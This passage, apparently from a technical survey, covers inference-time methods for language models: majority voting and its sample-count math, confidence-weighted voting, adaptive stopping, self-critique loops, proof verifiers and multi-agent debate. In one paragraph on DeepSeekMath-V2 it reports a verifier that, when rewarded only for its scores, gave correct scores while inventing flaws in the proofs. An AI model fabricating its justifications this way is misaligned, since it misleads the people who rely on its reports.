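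More varied samples don't necessarily improve voting, however. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) contrasts voting with best-of-n on this point. If a new prompt raises the probability of the right answer from 5 to 15 percent while a wrong answer stays at 50 percent, best-of-n has more correct samples to choose from, but a vote over many samples still returns the wrong answer.

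### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Two extra votes change the outcome only if the earlier votes split as evenly as possible and both new ones go against the leader. With two possible answers, going from 2m − 1 to 2m + 1 votes therefore changes accuracy by

(2m − 1 choose m) · [p(1 − p)]ᵐ · (2p − 1)

The last factor makes the change positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. The middle factor shrinks fastest when p is far from one half. A question that the model nearly always gets right therefore gains almost everything from the first few votes, while one just below one half keeps losing for much longer. If half the questions have p = 0.85 and half have p = 0.4, accuracy peaks at three votes:

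| Votes | p = 0.85 | p = 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.939 | 0.352 | 0.646 |
| 5 | 0.973 | 0.317 | 0.645 |
| 7 | 0.988 | 0.290 | 0.639 |
| No limit | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

With an equal mix of p = 0.65 and p = 0.1, accuracy does the opposite, falling slightly before rising. Chen and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall when GPT-3.5 checked 500 factual claims with up to 1,000 votes on each. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that for some mixtures of difficulty, accuracy even reverses direction infinitely many times, so a rise over the first few budgets doesn't guarantee a further rise.

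*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that on newer models the gains from voting level off early and sometimes turn into losses at high sample counts. It suggests that extra samples add noise to questions the model had already solved. That explanation is doubtful, since more votes make the correct answer more certain to win on such questions. The losses more likely come from questions where the model's most common answer is wrong.

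### How many votes are enough

Let Δ be the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. After n samples, the right answer leads by nΔ votes on average, and the random variation in that lead grows as √n. Voting is therefore reliable when nΔ is well above √n, or equivalently when n is well above 1/Δ². *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance that each wrong answer ties or beats the right one, then adds the bounds. With A possible answers, the chance of a wrong result is at most (A − 1) · exp(−nΔ²/2).

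Best-of-n with a perfect verifier needs only one right sample. The right answer's probability is at least Δ, so the chance that n samples all miss it is at most (1 − Δ)ⁿ, which is small once n is a few times 1/Δ. Huang and colleagues use this argument and the one for voting to derive the two results in the previous section, 1/Δ² samples for voting and 1/Δ for best-of-n. They also construct questions on which fewer samples are not enough.

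On the easier question in the running example, where Δ is 0.2, voting needs about 65 samples to be right 95 percent of the time, while best-of-n with a perfect verifier needs four. If p fell to 0.51, Δ would be 0.02, and voting would need about 6,800 samples. Best-of-n would need only five, far below 1/Δ = 50. This is because the rates 1/Δ² for voting and 1/Δ for best-of-n describe worst cases, which occur on different kinds of question. Voting needs the most samples when two answers are nearly tied, whereas best-of-n needs the most when the right answer is rare. Δ can be positive in that second case only if each wrong answer is even rarer.

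The result for best-of-n assumes a score that is highest only for the right answer. Huang and colleagues argue that this assumption loses no generality when Δ is positive, because the model's probability of giving each answer is such a score. In practice, an operator doesn't know those probabilities and would have to estimate them by sampling, which is what a vote already does. The saving therefore requires an independent and accurate verifier. An imperfect verifier is limited by the accuracy ceiling described in the previous section. If Δ is negative, voting with many samples fails, but best-of-n with a perfect verifier still succeeds if p is above zero.

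### Reasoning models repeat their mistakes

Voting works best when wrong answers differ from one another. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether long reasoning changes how much they differ by running two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. Each model had the same weights in both modes, so differences in training could not explain the results. Each model answered every question in five benchmarks eight times.

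In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On 500 competition problems, the probability rose from 37.9 to 50.9 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. The pattern also held in all nine comparisons restricted to questions that both modes often got wrong, so the harder questions that reasoning leaves unsolved do not fully explain it.

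A repeated mistake is harder to outvote, but reasoning also made mistakes rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9 to 13.6 percent. These effects roughly cancelled out. For both the reasoning and non-reasoning models in the study, eight votes closed about a quarter of the gap between single-attempt accuracy and a perfect score on the competition problems.

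Agreement among samples is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it may seem. Wang and colleagues found that it tracked accuracy closely on grade-school problems. Bahuguna grouped GPQA Diamond questions by how strongly the samples agreed. In each model's highest-agreement group, the most common answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time for Qwen and 28.6 percent for Llama.

### Weighting votes by confidence

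A plain vote counts a hesitant trace as much as a confident one. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, propose DeepConf, which uses the model's token probabilities to treat them differently. The confidence at one position in the text is

C = −(1/k) · Σ log P(j), summed over the k most probable tokens

C is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other tokens' log-probabilities are then very negative and the minus sign makes them positive. With k = 2, probabilities of 50 and 50 percent give C = 0.69, and probabilities of 99 and 1 percent give 2.31. A trace's score can be the average of C over the whole text, over its least confident stretches, or over its last 2,048 tokens. The decoder weights each trace's vote by this score, and it can also discard low-scoring traces before the vote.

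Weighting alone does very little. In tests with 512 traces per question, weighting by average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Keeping only the top 10 percent of traces, ranked by confidence near the end, had larger effects in both directions:

| Model and competition | Plain vote | Weighted vote, all traces | Weighted vote, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
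| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 91.2% |

Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to confident mistakes. Each figure is an average over 64 repeated draws from a fixed pool of traces. Averaging removes much of the variation due to sampling, but not the variation due to which questions a competition contains. With about 30 questions, one question is worth more than 3 points.

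Other studies also find little benefit from weighting votes by confidence. Althoubi tried seven confidence-based methods on eight model configurations and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5 percent of the time. This is to be expected, because the minority in a four-to-three vote wins only if its traces have an average weight more than a third higher than the majority's. The study didn't test filtering, so it doesn't contradict the larger gains from DeepConf.

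Filtering can also save tokens during generation. DeepConf first completes 16 traces to set a confidence threshold, then cuts off any later trace whose confidence over a 2,048-token window falls below that threshold. It stops sampling once one answer holds 95 percent of the vote weight. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the strict version used 84.7 percent fewer tokens than a vote over 512 traces, and accuracy rose from 97.1 to 97.9 percent. On HMMT 2025, it used 76.2 percent fewer tokens, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

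DeepConf needs token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) notes this limitation and found only a small benefit on one set of web tasks, where the best version of DeepConf scored 43.8 percent and plain voting scored 43.2 percent.

### Stopping when the leader is safe

The seven-sample vote described earlier can stop at four equal answers without any risk of changing the result. Accepting a small risk saves much more. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which checks after every sample whether the leading answer is likely to stay ahead. Its faster version looks only at the top two answers. If they have v₁ and v₂ votes and every split between them was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the leader is really the more common one is

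∫ tᵛ¹(1 − t)ᵛ² dt from ½ to 1, divided by the same integral from 0 to 1

This equals the chance that v₁ + v₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most v₁ heads. Suppose the cap is 40 samples, the threshold is 0.95, and the answers arrive in the order 12, 12, 15, 12, 12, 12, 12.

| Votes for 12 | Votes for 15 | Probability that 12 is more common | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.875 | Continue |
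| 2 | 1 | 0.688 | Continue |
| 3 | 1 | 0.813 | Continue |
| 4 | 1 | 0.891 | Continue |
| 5 | 1 | 0.938 | Continue |
| 6 | 1 | 0.965 | Stop and return 12 |

The decoder stops after seven samples and saves 33 samples. Without the stray answer of 15, it would have stopped after four. The 0.965 is not the probability that 12 is correct. On the harder question in the running example, the same rule usually stops eventually on the wrong answer, because that is the answer the model gives most often.

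With a cap of 40 samples, GPT-3.5 needed 10 on average, and its accuracy was 76.2 percent instead of 76.4. The weaker Vicuna-13B gave less consistent answers and needed 21.7 samples.

Checking after every sample also gives the rule many chances to stop on a lucky streak. *ConSol* (2025) compares this to researchers who stop collecting data once a result looks significant. If the model prefers one answer by 51 to 49 percent, the first four samples all give the other answer 5.8 percent of the time. The rule's error rate therefore exceeds 5 percent at its first opportunity to stop, and later checks add more errors. *ConSol* uses a test designed for repeated checking. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes newer rules whose error guarantee holds whenever sampling stops, whether the goal is to identify an answer with more than half of the probability or the most common answer.

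Early-stopping self-consistency uses a simpler rule: it stops sampling when all the answers in a recent window, such as the last five, agree. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) report in *Escape Sky-high Cost* that it cut the number of samples by 80.1 percent on GSM8K but only 33.8 percent on the harder MATH problems, with comparable accuracy. Like Adaptive-Consistency, it saves the most samples where the model's answers rarely differ and voting helps little.

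### Setting the number of samples beforehand

To avoid the delay of drawing samples one after another, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seer Self-Consistency*, estimate the number needed from M quick answers that the model gives without reasoning. Seer measures how much these answers vary by their entropy,

E = −Σ w(a) · log w(a)

where w(a) is the share of answer a, weighted by the model's confidence. If E is below a tenth of log M, the model writes one full trace. If it is below a third of log M, the decoder uses half of the maximum N, and otherwise all of it. With eight equally confident quick answers, complete agreement leads to one trace, a split of seven to one to N/2, and a split of five, two and one to N.

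For Qwen3-4B without its reasoning mode on GPQA Diamond, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Output tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of votes | 57.6% | 24,400 | 6.5 |
| Adaptive-Consistency | 57.3% | 16,200 | 11.3 |
| Early-stopping self-consistency | 57.6% | 18,200 | 11.8 |
| Seer | 57.1% | 13,000 | 3.7 |

Seer saves fewer tokens when quick answers vary on nearly every question. On AIME 2024, with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it cut tokens by only 8 percent, while Adaptive-Consistency cut them by 35 percent but took longer. An operator might still prefer Seer there if response time matters more than token charges.

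### When answers cannot be matched exactly

Two essays with the same message rarely share their exact wording, so counting identical answers usually gives each essay one vote. Some answers, such as programs, can be compared indirectly. Aggarwal and colleagues run every candidate program on the same test inputs and count two programs as equal if all their outputs match. More generally, Hariri and colleagues describe voting as choosing the answer with the highest average agreement with all the samples, where agreement is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Replacing this exact match with a measure of similarity extends the method to free text.

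In universal self-consistency, the model takes all the samples as input and selects the most consistent one. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, found that it matched ordinary voting on mathematics and improved summaries and open-ended answers. The method adds a model call whose input grows with every sample.

Clustering the samples avoids that call. *ModeX* (2026) groups samples by how many words and short phrases they share, then returns the most central text of the dominant group. Word overlap can miss paraphrases, so *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, 2026) uses a separate network to turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. It then groups nearby vectors and returns the answer closest on average to the others in the largest group.

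Their study, from November 2026, tested this on three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, with up to 64 samples for each of 250 prompts. Voting helped on mathematics, raising Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 59 to 67.5 percent with 32 samples in a larger run of 200 problems. On open-ended prompts, it added at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale scored by another language model, and on longer factual answers it made no measurable difference. Universal self-consistency was erratic on these small models, which evaluate their own answers poorly. With Qwen2.5-3B, it added 0.33 points on open-ended prompts with 8 samples but nothing measurable with 64, and it lowered accuracy on 50 mathematics problems by 12 percentage points with 16 samples.

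The open-ended samples were too alike for any selection rule to matter much. When asked "Should I buy a horse?", Qwen opened all 64 answers the same way and varied only the factors it listed. On a typical open-ended prompt, 97 percent of its samples fell into one group, compared with 38 percent for the same model before instruction tuning. These shares may overstate the similarity, because answers with the same layout but different content can be grouped together.

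Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 produced more variety but lowered the quality of a single answer by 0.81 points, and voting recovered only 0.17 of that. Ahmed and Elafifi did not test other ways of adding variety, or the effect of voting on open-ended answers from larger models. They also warn that when samples differ on a question with several reasonable answers, returning the largest group hides the minority views from the user.

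## Self-critique and repeated revision

In revision, the model reads its earlier answer and writes a new one. Unlike a vote, which can only return an answer found in at least one sample, revision can produce an answer that none of the first attempts gave, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Each round of self-critique adds a critique and a rewrite. The running example assumed critiques as long as full attempts. If critiques are only 250 tokens, a round takes 750 tokens, so a budget of 3,500 allows a first answer and four rounds.

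### Self-Refine, Reflexion and outside feedback

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a single model to write an answer, give feedback on it and revise it, for up to four rounds. The feedback prompt calls for comments specific enough to act on, such as a suggestion to replace a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to N with the formula N(N + 1)/2. Each revision prompt includes all earlier drafts and feedback, so the input grows with every round.

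The gains were large on tasks where a reader can see what a draft is missing. Judges preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies to its first ones by 74.6 to 25.4 percent. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. The specificity of the feedback also mattered. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

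In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model restarts the whole task instead of editing a draft. An evaluator scores each attempt, and after a failure the model writes a short note on what went wrong. The prompt for the next attempt includes up to three recent notes. The evaluator can be a language model, a fixed rule or a set of tests that the model wrote itself. In AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks, a rule flagged any attempt in which the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. With this rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated attempts.

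Other loops use feedback from outside the model, such as the output of a test suite. A failed test gives the model information that it lacked when it wrote the program. Revision without such feedback, where the model has only its own judgement to rely on, is called intrinsic self-correction. The theory of sample complexity by Huang and colleagues, used in the sections on best-of-n and voting, also covers feedback. They prove that a suitably built transformer can use the scores of its earlier attempts to learn which approach suits a question. This makes later attempts more likely to succeed, whereas independent samples all have the same probability of success, p.

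### A two-state model

Let c be the probability that a right answer is still right after a round, and r the probability that a round repairs a wrong one. If accuracy before the round is a, accuracy after it is

c · a + r · (1 − a)

The round gains r(1 − a) and loses (1 − c)a. The gain is larger as long as a is below

a* = r / (r + 1 − c)

At a*, gains and losses cancel out. Each round multiplies the distance to a* by c − r, so after t rounds, starting from a₀, accuracy is

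a* − (c − r)ᵗ · (a* − a₀)

If c is greater than r, accuracy moves steadily towards a* from above or below, and the starting point affects only how far it moves.

| Rounds | Easier question, c = 0.9, r = 0.2 | Harder question, c = 0.9, r = 0.2 | Easier question, c = 0.8, r = 0.1 | Harder question, c = 0.8, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.380 |
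| 2 | 0.634 | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.366 |
| 4 | 0.651 | 0.603 | 0.397 | 0.349 |
| No limit | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

With the same 3,500 tokens, a difference of 0.1 in each rate determines whether average accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.627 or falls to 0.373.

If the model ignored its earlier answer and tried again, c, r and a* would all equal p. A revision loop does better than a fresh attempt only if r/(1 − c) exceeds p/(1 − p). For a model that is right 95 percent of the time, the repair rate r must be more than 19 times the damage rate 1 − c.

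Both rates depend on the critic. Suppose it rejects a wrong draft with probability d and a right one with probability e. After a rejection, the rewrite is right with probability g if the draft was wrong and k if it was right. Then r = d · g and c = 1 − e(1 − k). With d = 0.5, e = 0.1, g = 0.4 and k = 0.5, accuracy approaches 0.8 over repeated revisions. If the critic never rejects a right draft, c = 1 and accuracy cannot fall. If it also approves every wrong draft, r = 0 and accuracy stays constant.

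Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this model in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight language models and eight datasets. They estimated c and r from a single round, and the predicted curves closely followed the measured accuracy over five rounds. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same, as the formula implies.

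The formula can still overestimate the gain from repeated revision when r varies across questions. Suppose every first draft is wrong and the loop never makes a right answer wrong. If r is 0.2 on every question, four rounds repair 59 percent of them. If r is 0.4 on half of the questions and 0 on the rest, the first round still repairs 20 percent, but four rounds repair only 44 percent, and further rounds can never repair more than 50 percent.

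### Measuring the two rates

An operator can estimate c and r by running one round on questions with known answers. Of the answers that were right at first, the share still right afterwards is c. Of those that were wrong, the share now right is r. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, published such counts for several open-weight models on GSM8K and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The limits in the last column follow from those counts:

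| Model and task | c | r | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one round | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.81 | 0.35 | 17.4% | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 0.96 | 0.48 | 79.5% | 86.1% | 92.0% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 0.99 | 0.21 | 85.8% | 87.6% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 0.95 | 0.35 | 89.3% | 88.2% | 86.5% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger one's rate, but it still gained 25.5 points because it started with so few right answers. The larger one lost about 1 point. The smaller model's starting score is suspiciously low, though. An older Llama model of the same size solved 27 percent of much harder competition problems in Iyengar's tests, so the first prompt or the length limit probably lowered the smaller model's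 score.

A small labelled set can reveal serious damage from revision but not a modest benefit. Suppose a model first answers 120 of 200 questions correctly. If a round of revision preserves 90% of the right answers (c = 0.9) and repairs 20% of the wrong ones (r = 0.2), it repairs 16 answers and damages 12. That is a net gain of 4, but chance alone can shift the figure by about 10 either way. With c = 0.8 and r = 0.1, the net loss is 16, which is large enough to detect. Yang, Zhang and colleagues drew five responses per question, which reduces the noise in the estimates without requiring more labels but can't make up for having too few different questions.

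### Revision without new information

Early reports of self-correction often depended on the answer key. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) first repeated the usual procedure, which checks each answer against the key and stops once it is correct, forcing c to 1. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent with this procedure, but fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after one round without the key. GPT-4, also without the key, fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two on a sample of 200 GSM8K questions.

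Reflexion's experiments on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, had the same leak because the program checked each answer against the correct one before deciding whether to retry. The written notes probably helped, since agents that retried without them solved none of the questions they had failed at first. But a user with a new question has no answer key, so the agent can't use this check to decide when to retry.

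Weak first prompts can also make revision look better than it is. One Self-Refine task asks for a sentence containing up to 30 given words, and in the original experiment, revision raised ChatGPT's score from 44 to 67 percent. When Huang, Chen and colleagues moved the detailed instructions from the feedback prompt into the first prompt, the score was 81.8 percent before revision and 75.1 percent after.

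Results for newer models are more mixed. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on three tasks and found that one revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Zhang also compared five revision prompts on BoolQ using the same first answers. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral prompt by the least. Prompts that pushed harder for a change turned more right answers into wrong ones and didn't correct enough wrong answers to make up for it.

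How much self-correction helps depends largely on whether the model can check its answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) included a logic task in which the model looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 93.6 percent, and it damaged no right answers. On a multiple-choice reasoning test, the same model repaired 12.75 percent of all questions and damaged 13.25 percent. It therefore kept 62 percent of its right answers (c = 0.62) and repaired 20 percent of its wrong ones (r = 0.20). At those rates, repeated revision would bring accuracy to a limit of 34 percent, slightly below the 35 percent at which the model started. Gemini 3 Pro, which already scored 84 percent on this test, gained about 1 point.

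A second round of self-review can undo part of the gain from the first. *SciΠvot* (2026) tests models on the decisions a lead scientist makes at turning points in a project. In each review, a model could read more of the project files and change its answer, but it wasn't told whether its earlier answer was right. Across five models, the first review corrected 422 errors and introduced 302, raising average accuracy from 39.2 to 44.0 percent. If the models had corrected and introduced errors at the same rates in the second review, accuracy would have risen to about 46 percent, but it fell to 42.3. In one case, Claude Opus switched from a wrong plan to the right one, then returned to the wrong plan based on a premise that the project's code contradicted.

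Self-review can leave a model's score almost unchanged. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), models that reviewed their own answers to 500 questions ended within five questions of their original scores. A model may find errors more easily when they don't appear to be its own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites experiments by Tsui on 14 open models without reasoning training. On average, these models failed to correct 64.5 percent of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the same text came from outside. The paper proposes reviewing work in a fresh session, where the model sees the text as outside input, but it does not directly measure whether this helps models correct more of these errors.

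An operator can also try to predict which answers need revising. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, but revising only the answers selected by a trained classifier raised it to 86.0. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal reasoning, the classifier blocked every useful revision, so a gain of almost 28 points was lost. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that all the classifiers were tested on truly separate data.

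### Training a model to correct itself

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues measured how Gemini 1.5 Flash revised its solutions to competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 52.6 to 41.4 percent, because the model corrected its answers to 4.6 percent of the problems but changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8 percent. It therefore corrected about 10 percent of its wrong answers (r = 0.10) and kept about 70 percent of its right ones (c = 0.70). Further rounds at the same rates would have moved accuracy towards 24 percent.

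Training the model on examples of good corrections did not solve the problem. After training on its own successful corrections, it changed correct answers to incorrect ones on 19.6 percent of the problems, perhaps because every example involved changing the answer. Another version also trained on pairs in which both answers were correct, and it learned to make revisions that did not affect whether an answer was correct. Examples made from an older model's mistakes were also a poor match because the trained model made different ones.

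The team's solution, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning to train the model on its own current errors. The first stage improves the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's, so that the model can't succeed merely by perfecting its first answer and repeating it. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second. After this training, revision raised accuracy by 4.4 points. The training helped mostly by teaching the model to leave right answers alone. The share of problems where revision made a right answer wrong fell from 15.8 to 1.4 percent, while the share where it made a wrong answer right rose only from 4.6 to 5.8 percent.

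### Checking and refining proofs

A proof is harder to assess than a numerical answer because every step has to hold. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained the verifier first, on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. When only the score was rewarded, the verifier could give a bad proof the right score but invent the flaw, so they trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws exist. With its help, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

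The team then trained the proof-writing model to assess its own proofs. The proof's score accounts for 76 percent of the reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment accounts for the rest. If a proof deserves a score of 0, the model receives 0.24 for accurately saying so and nothing for claiming the proof is complete. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), average proof quality rose as the model made more attempts in sequence, up to eight, though the team measured quality with its own verifier.

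A much larger search starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. In each later round, it rewrites each of the 64 best proofs so far eight times, using a different critique each time. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. Human experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition where the best human score was 90.

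A similar system took part officially in IMO 2026. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which used three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra without a formal proof checker or other tools. The first round produced 384 proofs per problem. Two of the versions each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. Otherwise, the system rewrote up to 16 of the best proofs using their critiques, for up to eight rounds. It scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold, and found its submitted proofs after generating about 707 million tokens.

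The rule is strict because accepting a wrong proof does more harm than rejecting a correct one. An accepted wrong proof ends the search for that problem, while a rejected correct proof stays in the pool, where the system can still improve or submit it. On a test set of 300 difficult proofs, the rule rejected 81.3 percent of the correct proofs but accepted only 1.1 percent of the wrong ones. Requiring 14 votes out of 16 would have lowered the false rejections to 59.4 percent but raised the false acceptances to 17.0 percent.

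At the competition, a first-round proof was good enough for three of the four fully solved problems. Refinement mattered more on the team's 30 development problems, where the number with an accepted proof rose from 13 after the first round to 23 after the second and eventually 25. Doubling one version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 had produced an accepted proof for only one more problem, so the critiques probably helped more than extra samples would have.

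Bare self-critique usually asks one model for one opinion and keeps the last draft, even if it is worse than an earlier one. These proof systems collect many separate judgements, keep earlier drafts in a pool and return the one with the best score. They also use models trained to find faults. This training may not be essential, since Moshkov and colleagues mention a 2025 pipeline by Huang and Yang that reached gold-medal level by checking and refining with publicly available models. But it addresses a weakness reported in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), that a model can often find the gap in a solution only when it also sees a reference solution. The paper's method trains the verifier to reproduce those better-informed critiques without the reference.

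Adding more judgements doesn't remove errors that all the judges share. Nemotron's verifier and a separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic both put the IMO entry at about 32 points. The official graders gave it 30, and the difference came from two problems where both sets of models had overrated the proofs. On the development problems, one accepted proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument. The jury gave it 0, but all three Nemotron versions had given it full marks eight times out of eight.

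### Signs of a failing loop

A self-critique loop may never revise an answer if revision depends on the model finding an error. Mirzaei ran Reflexion with Qwen2.5-1.5B as its own evaluator, and the model judged every answer correct, although 26 percent were wrong on GSM8K and 54 percent on harder problems. Because it never revised, the procedure used only slightly more tokens than one chain of thought, averaging 323 on GSM8K compared with 292. Forcing the model to revise anyway lowered accuracy by about 3 points on both benchmarks, and the forced version did worse than plain sampling with the same token budget.

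A critic that approves nearly every answer limits how much revision can improve accuracy. In the Self-Refine experiments, ChatGPT's feedback on 94 percent of mathematics answers was that "everything looks good". Even if it had found and repaired an error in each of the remaining 6 percent, accuracy could have risen by only 6 points. To test a critic, an operator can give it a mixture of right and wrong answers and compare how often it approves each kind. If the two rates are close, its approval carries almost no information about whether an answer is right.

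A revision loop can also fail in the opposite way, by changing nearly every answer. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Stav and colleagues suggest adjusting the prompt or the task when the revision rate is this high. Answers that switch back and forth between rounds are another warning sign, and an operator can detect both signs without labels.

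A revision loop can damage answers while the score stays steady, because repairs can offset the damage. In Zhang's records for Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GSM8K, the loop repaired 27 answers and damaged 31, a net loss of 4. OLMo-3-7B's score stayed exactly the same for a different reason. The model had to choose between KEEP and CHANGE, and the program kept the first answer on all 1,301 questions that reached this step, 432 times by default.

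A revision can improve on the first attempt because it finishes work that the first attempt had no room to complete. About half of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's first traces hit their length limit. When that happens, an operator should try a higher limit on the first attempt before attributing any gain to self-critique.

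## Debate between copies of a model

"Debate" refers to two different procedures. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote, in order to reach a more accurate answer. In judged debate, two copies defend opposing answers before a weaker judge. This is a method of oversight, intended to help the judge decide a question it could not settle alone.

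### Answering, reading and revising

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues ran the basic form of multi-agent debate with copies of GPT-3.5. Each copy, or agent, first answers alone. In every later round, it receives the other agents' latest answers and a request to update its own. In one problem, the agents had to find the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent got 225 by trial and error, and another calculated the correct answer, 595. After reading the other solution, the first agent corrected its number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It accepted 595 a round later.

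The procedure is the debate decoder from the earlier pseudocode. Its budget limits the number of agents, m, and the number of rounds, r. When r = 0, the decoder is the same as self-consistency.

With three agents and two rounds, debate did best on both of these tests, each with 100 problems:

| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One answer, then self-reflection | 72.1% | 75.0% |
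| Vote | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Debate's lead over voting on GSM8K is about the size of the margin of error, but its lead on arithmetic is much larger. The agents also wrote more text in debate than in voting, so the table doesn't separate the effect of reading other answers from the effect of extra computation. In some debates every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which voting cannot do. In others, the agents agreed on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. Prompts that made agents hold on to their own solutions for longer led to slower agreement and better final answers.

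### What the reading costs

In a debate, m agents each write an opening answer and then a new answer in each of r further rounds. If each answer has s tokens and every agent reads all m answers from the previous round, including its own, the agents write m(r + 1)s tokens and re-read m²rs in total. With three agents, two further rounds and 500 tokens per answer, they make nine calls, write 4,500 tokens and re-read 9,000. Du and colleagues count the opening answers as a round in their illustrations, so a two-round debate by their count would take only six calls.

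At the prices in the running example, nine calls cost $32.40 per 1,000 questions. Nine independent samples and a vote cost $23.40 and write the same amount. The difference grows quickly, because doubling the number of agents doubles the writing but quadruples the reading:

| Agents, with two rounds | Calls | Tokens written | Answer tokens re-read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| 6 | 18 | 9,000 | 36,000 |
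| 12 | 36 | 18,000 | 144,000 |

One remedy is an extra call that summarises all the answers. With twelve agents and a 500-token summary, that call reads 6,000 tokens and the agents together read another 6,000, so the total per round is 12,000 tokens instead of 72,000. Du and colleagues found that summaries also improved the results. Another remedy is to let each agent read only a few neighbours' answers, which makes the total reading proportional to the number of agents.

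Debate is also slower than a vote, since two rounds after the opening answers mean 1,500 tokens in sequence instead of 500.

### Why the average belief may stay the same

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of the discussion from the effect of the vote that ends it. They ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks and compared a vote over the opening answers with a vote after several rounds. Average accuracy was:

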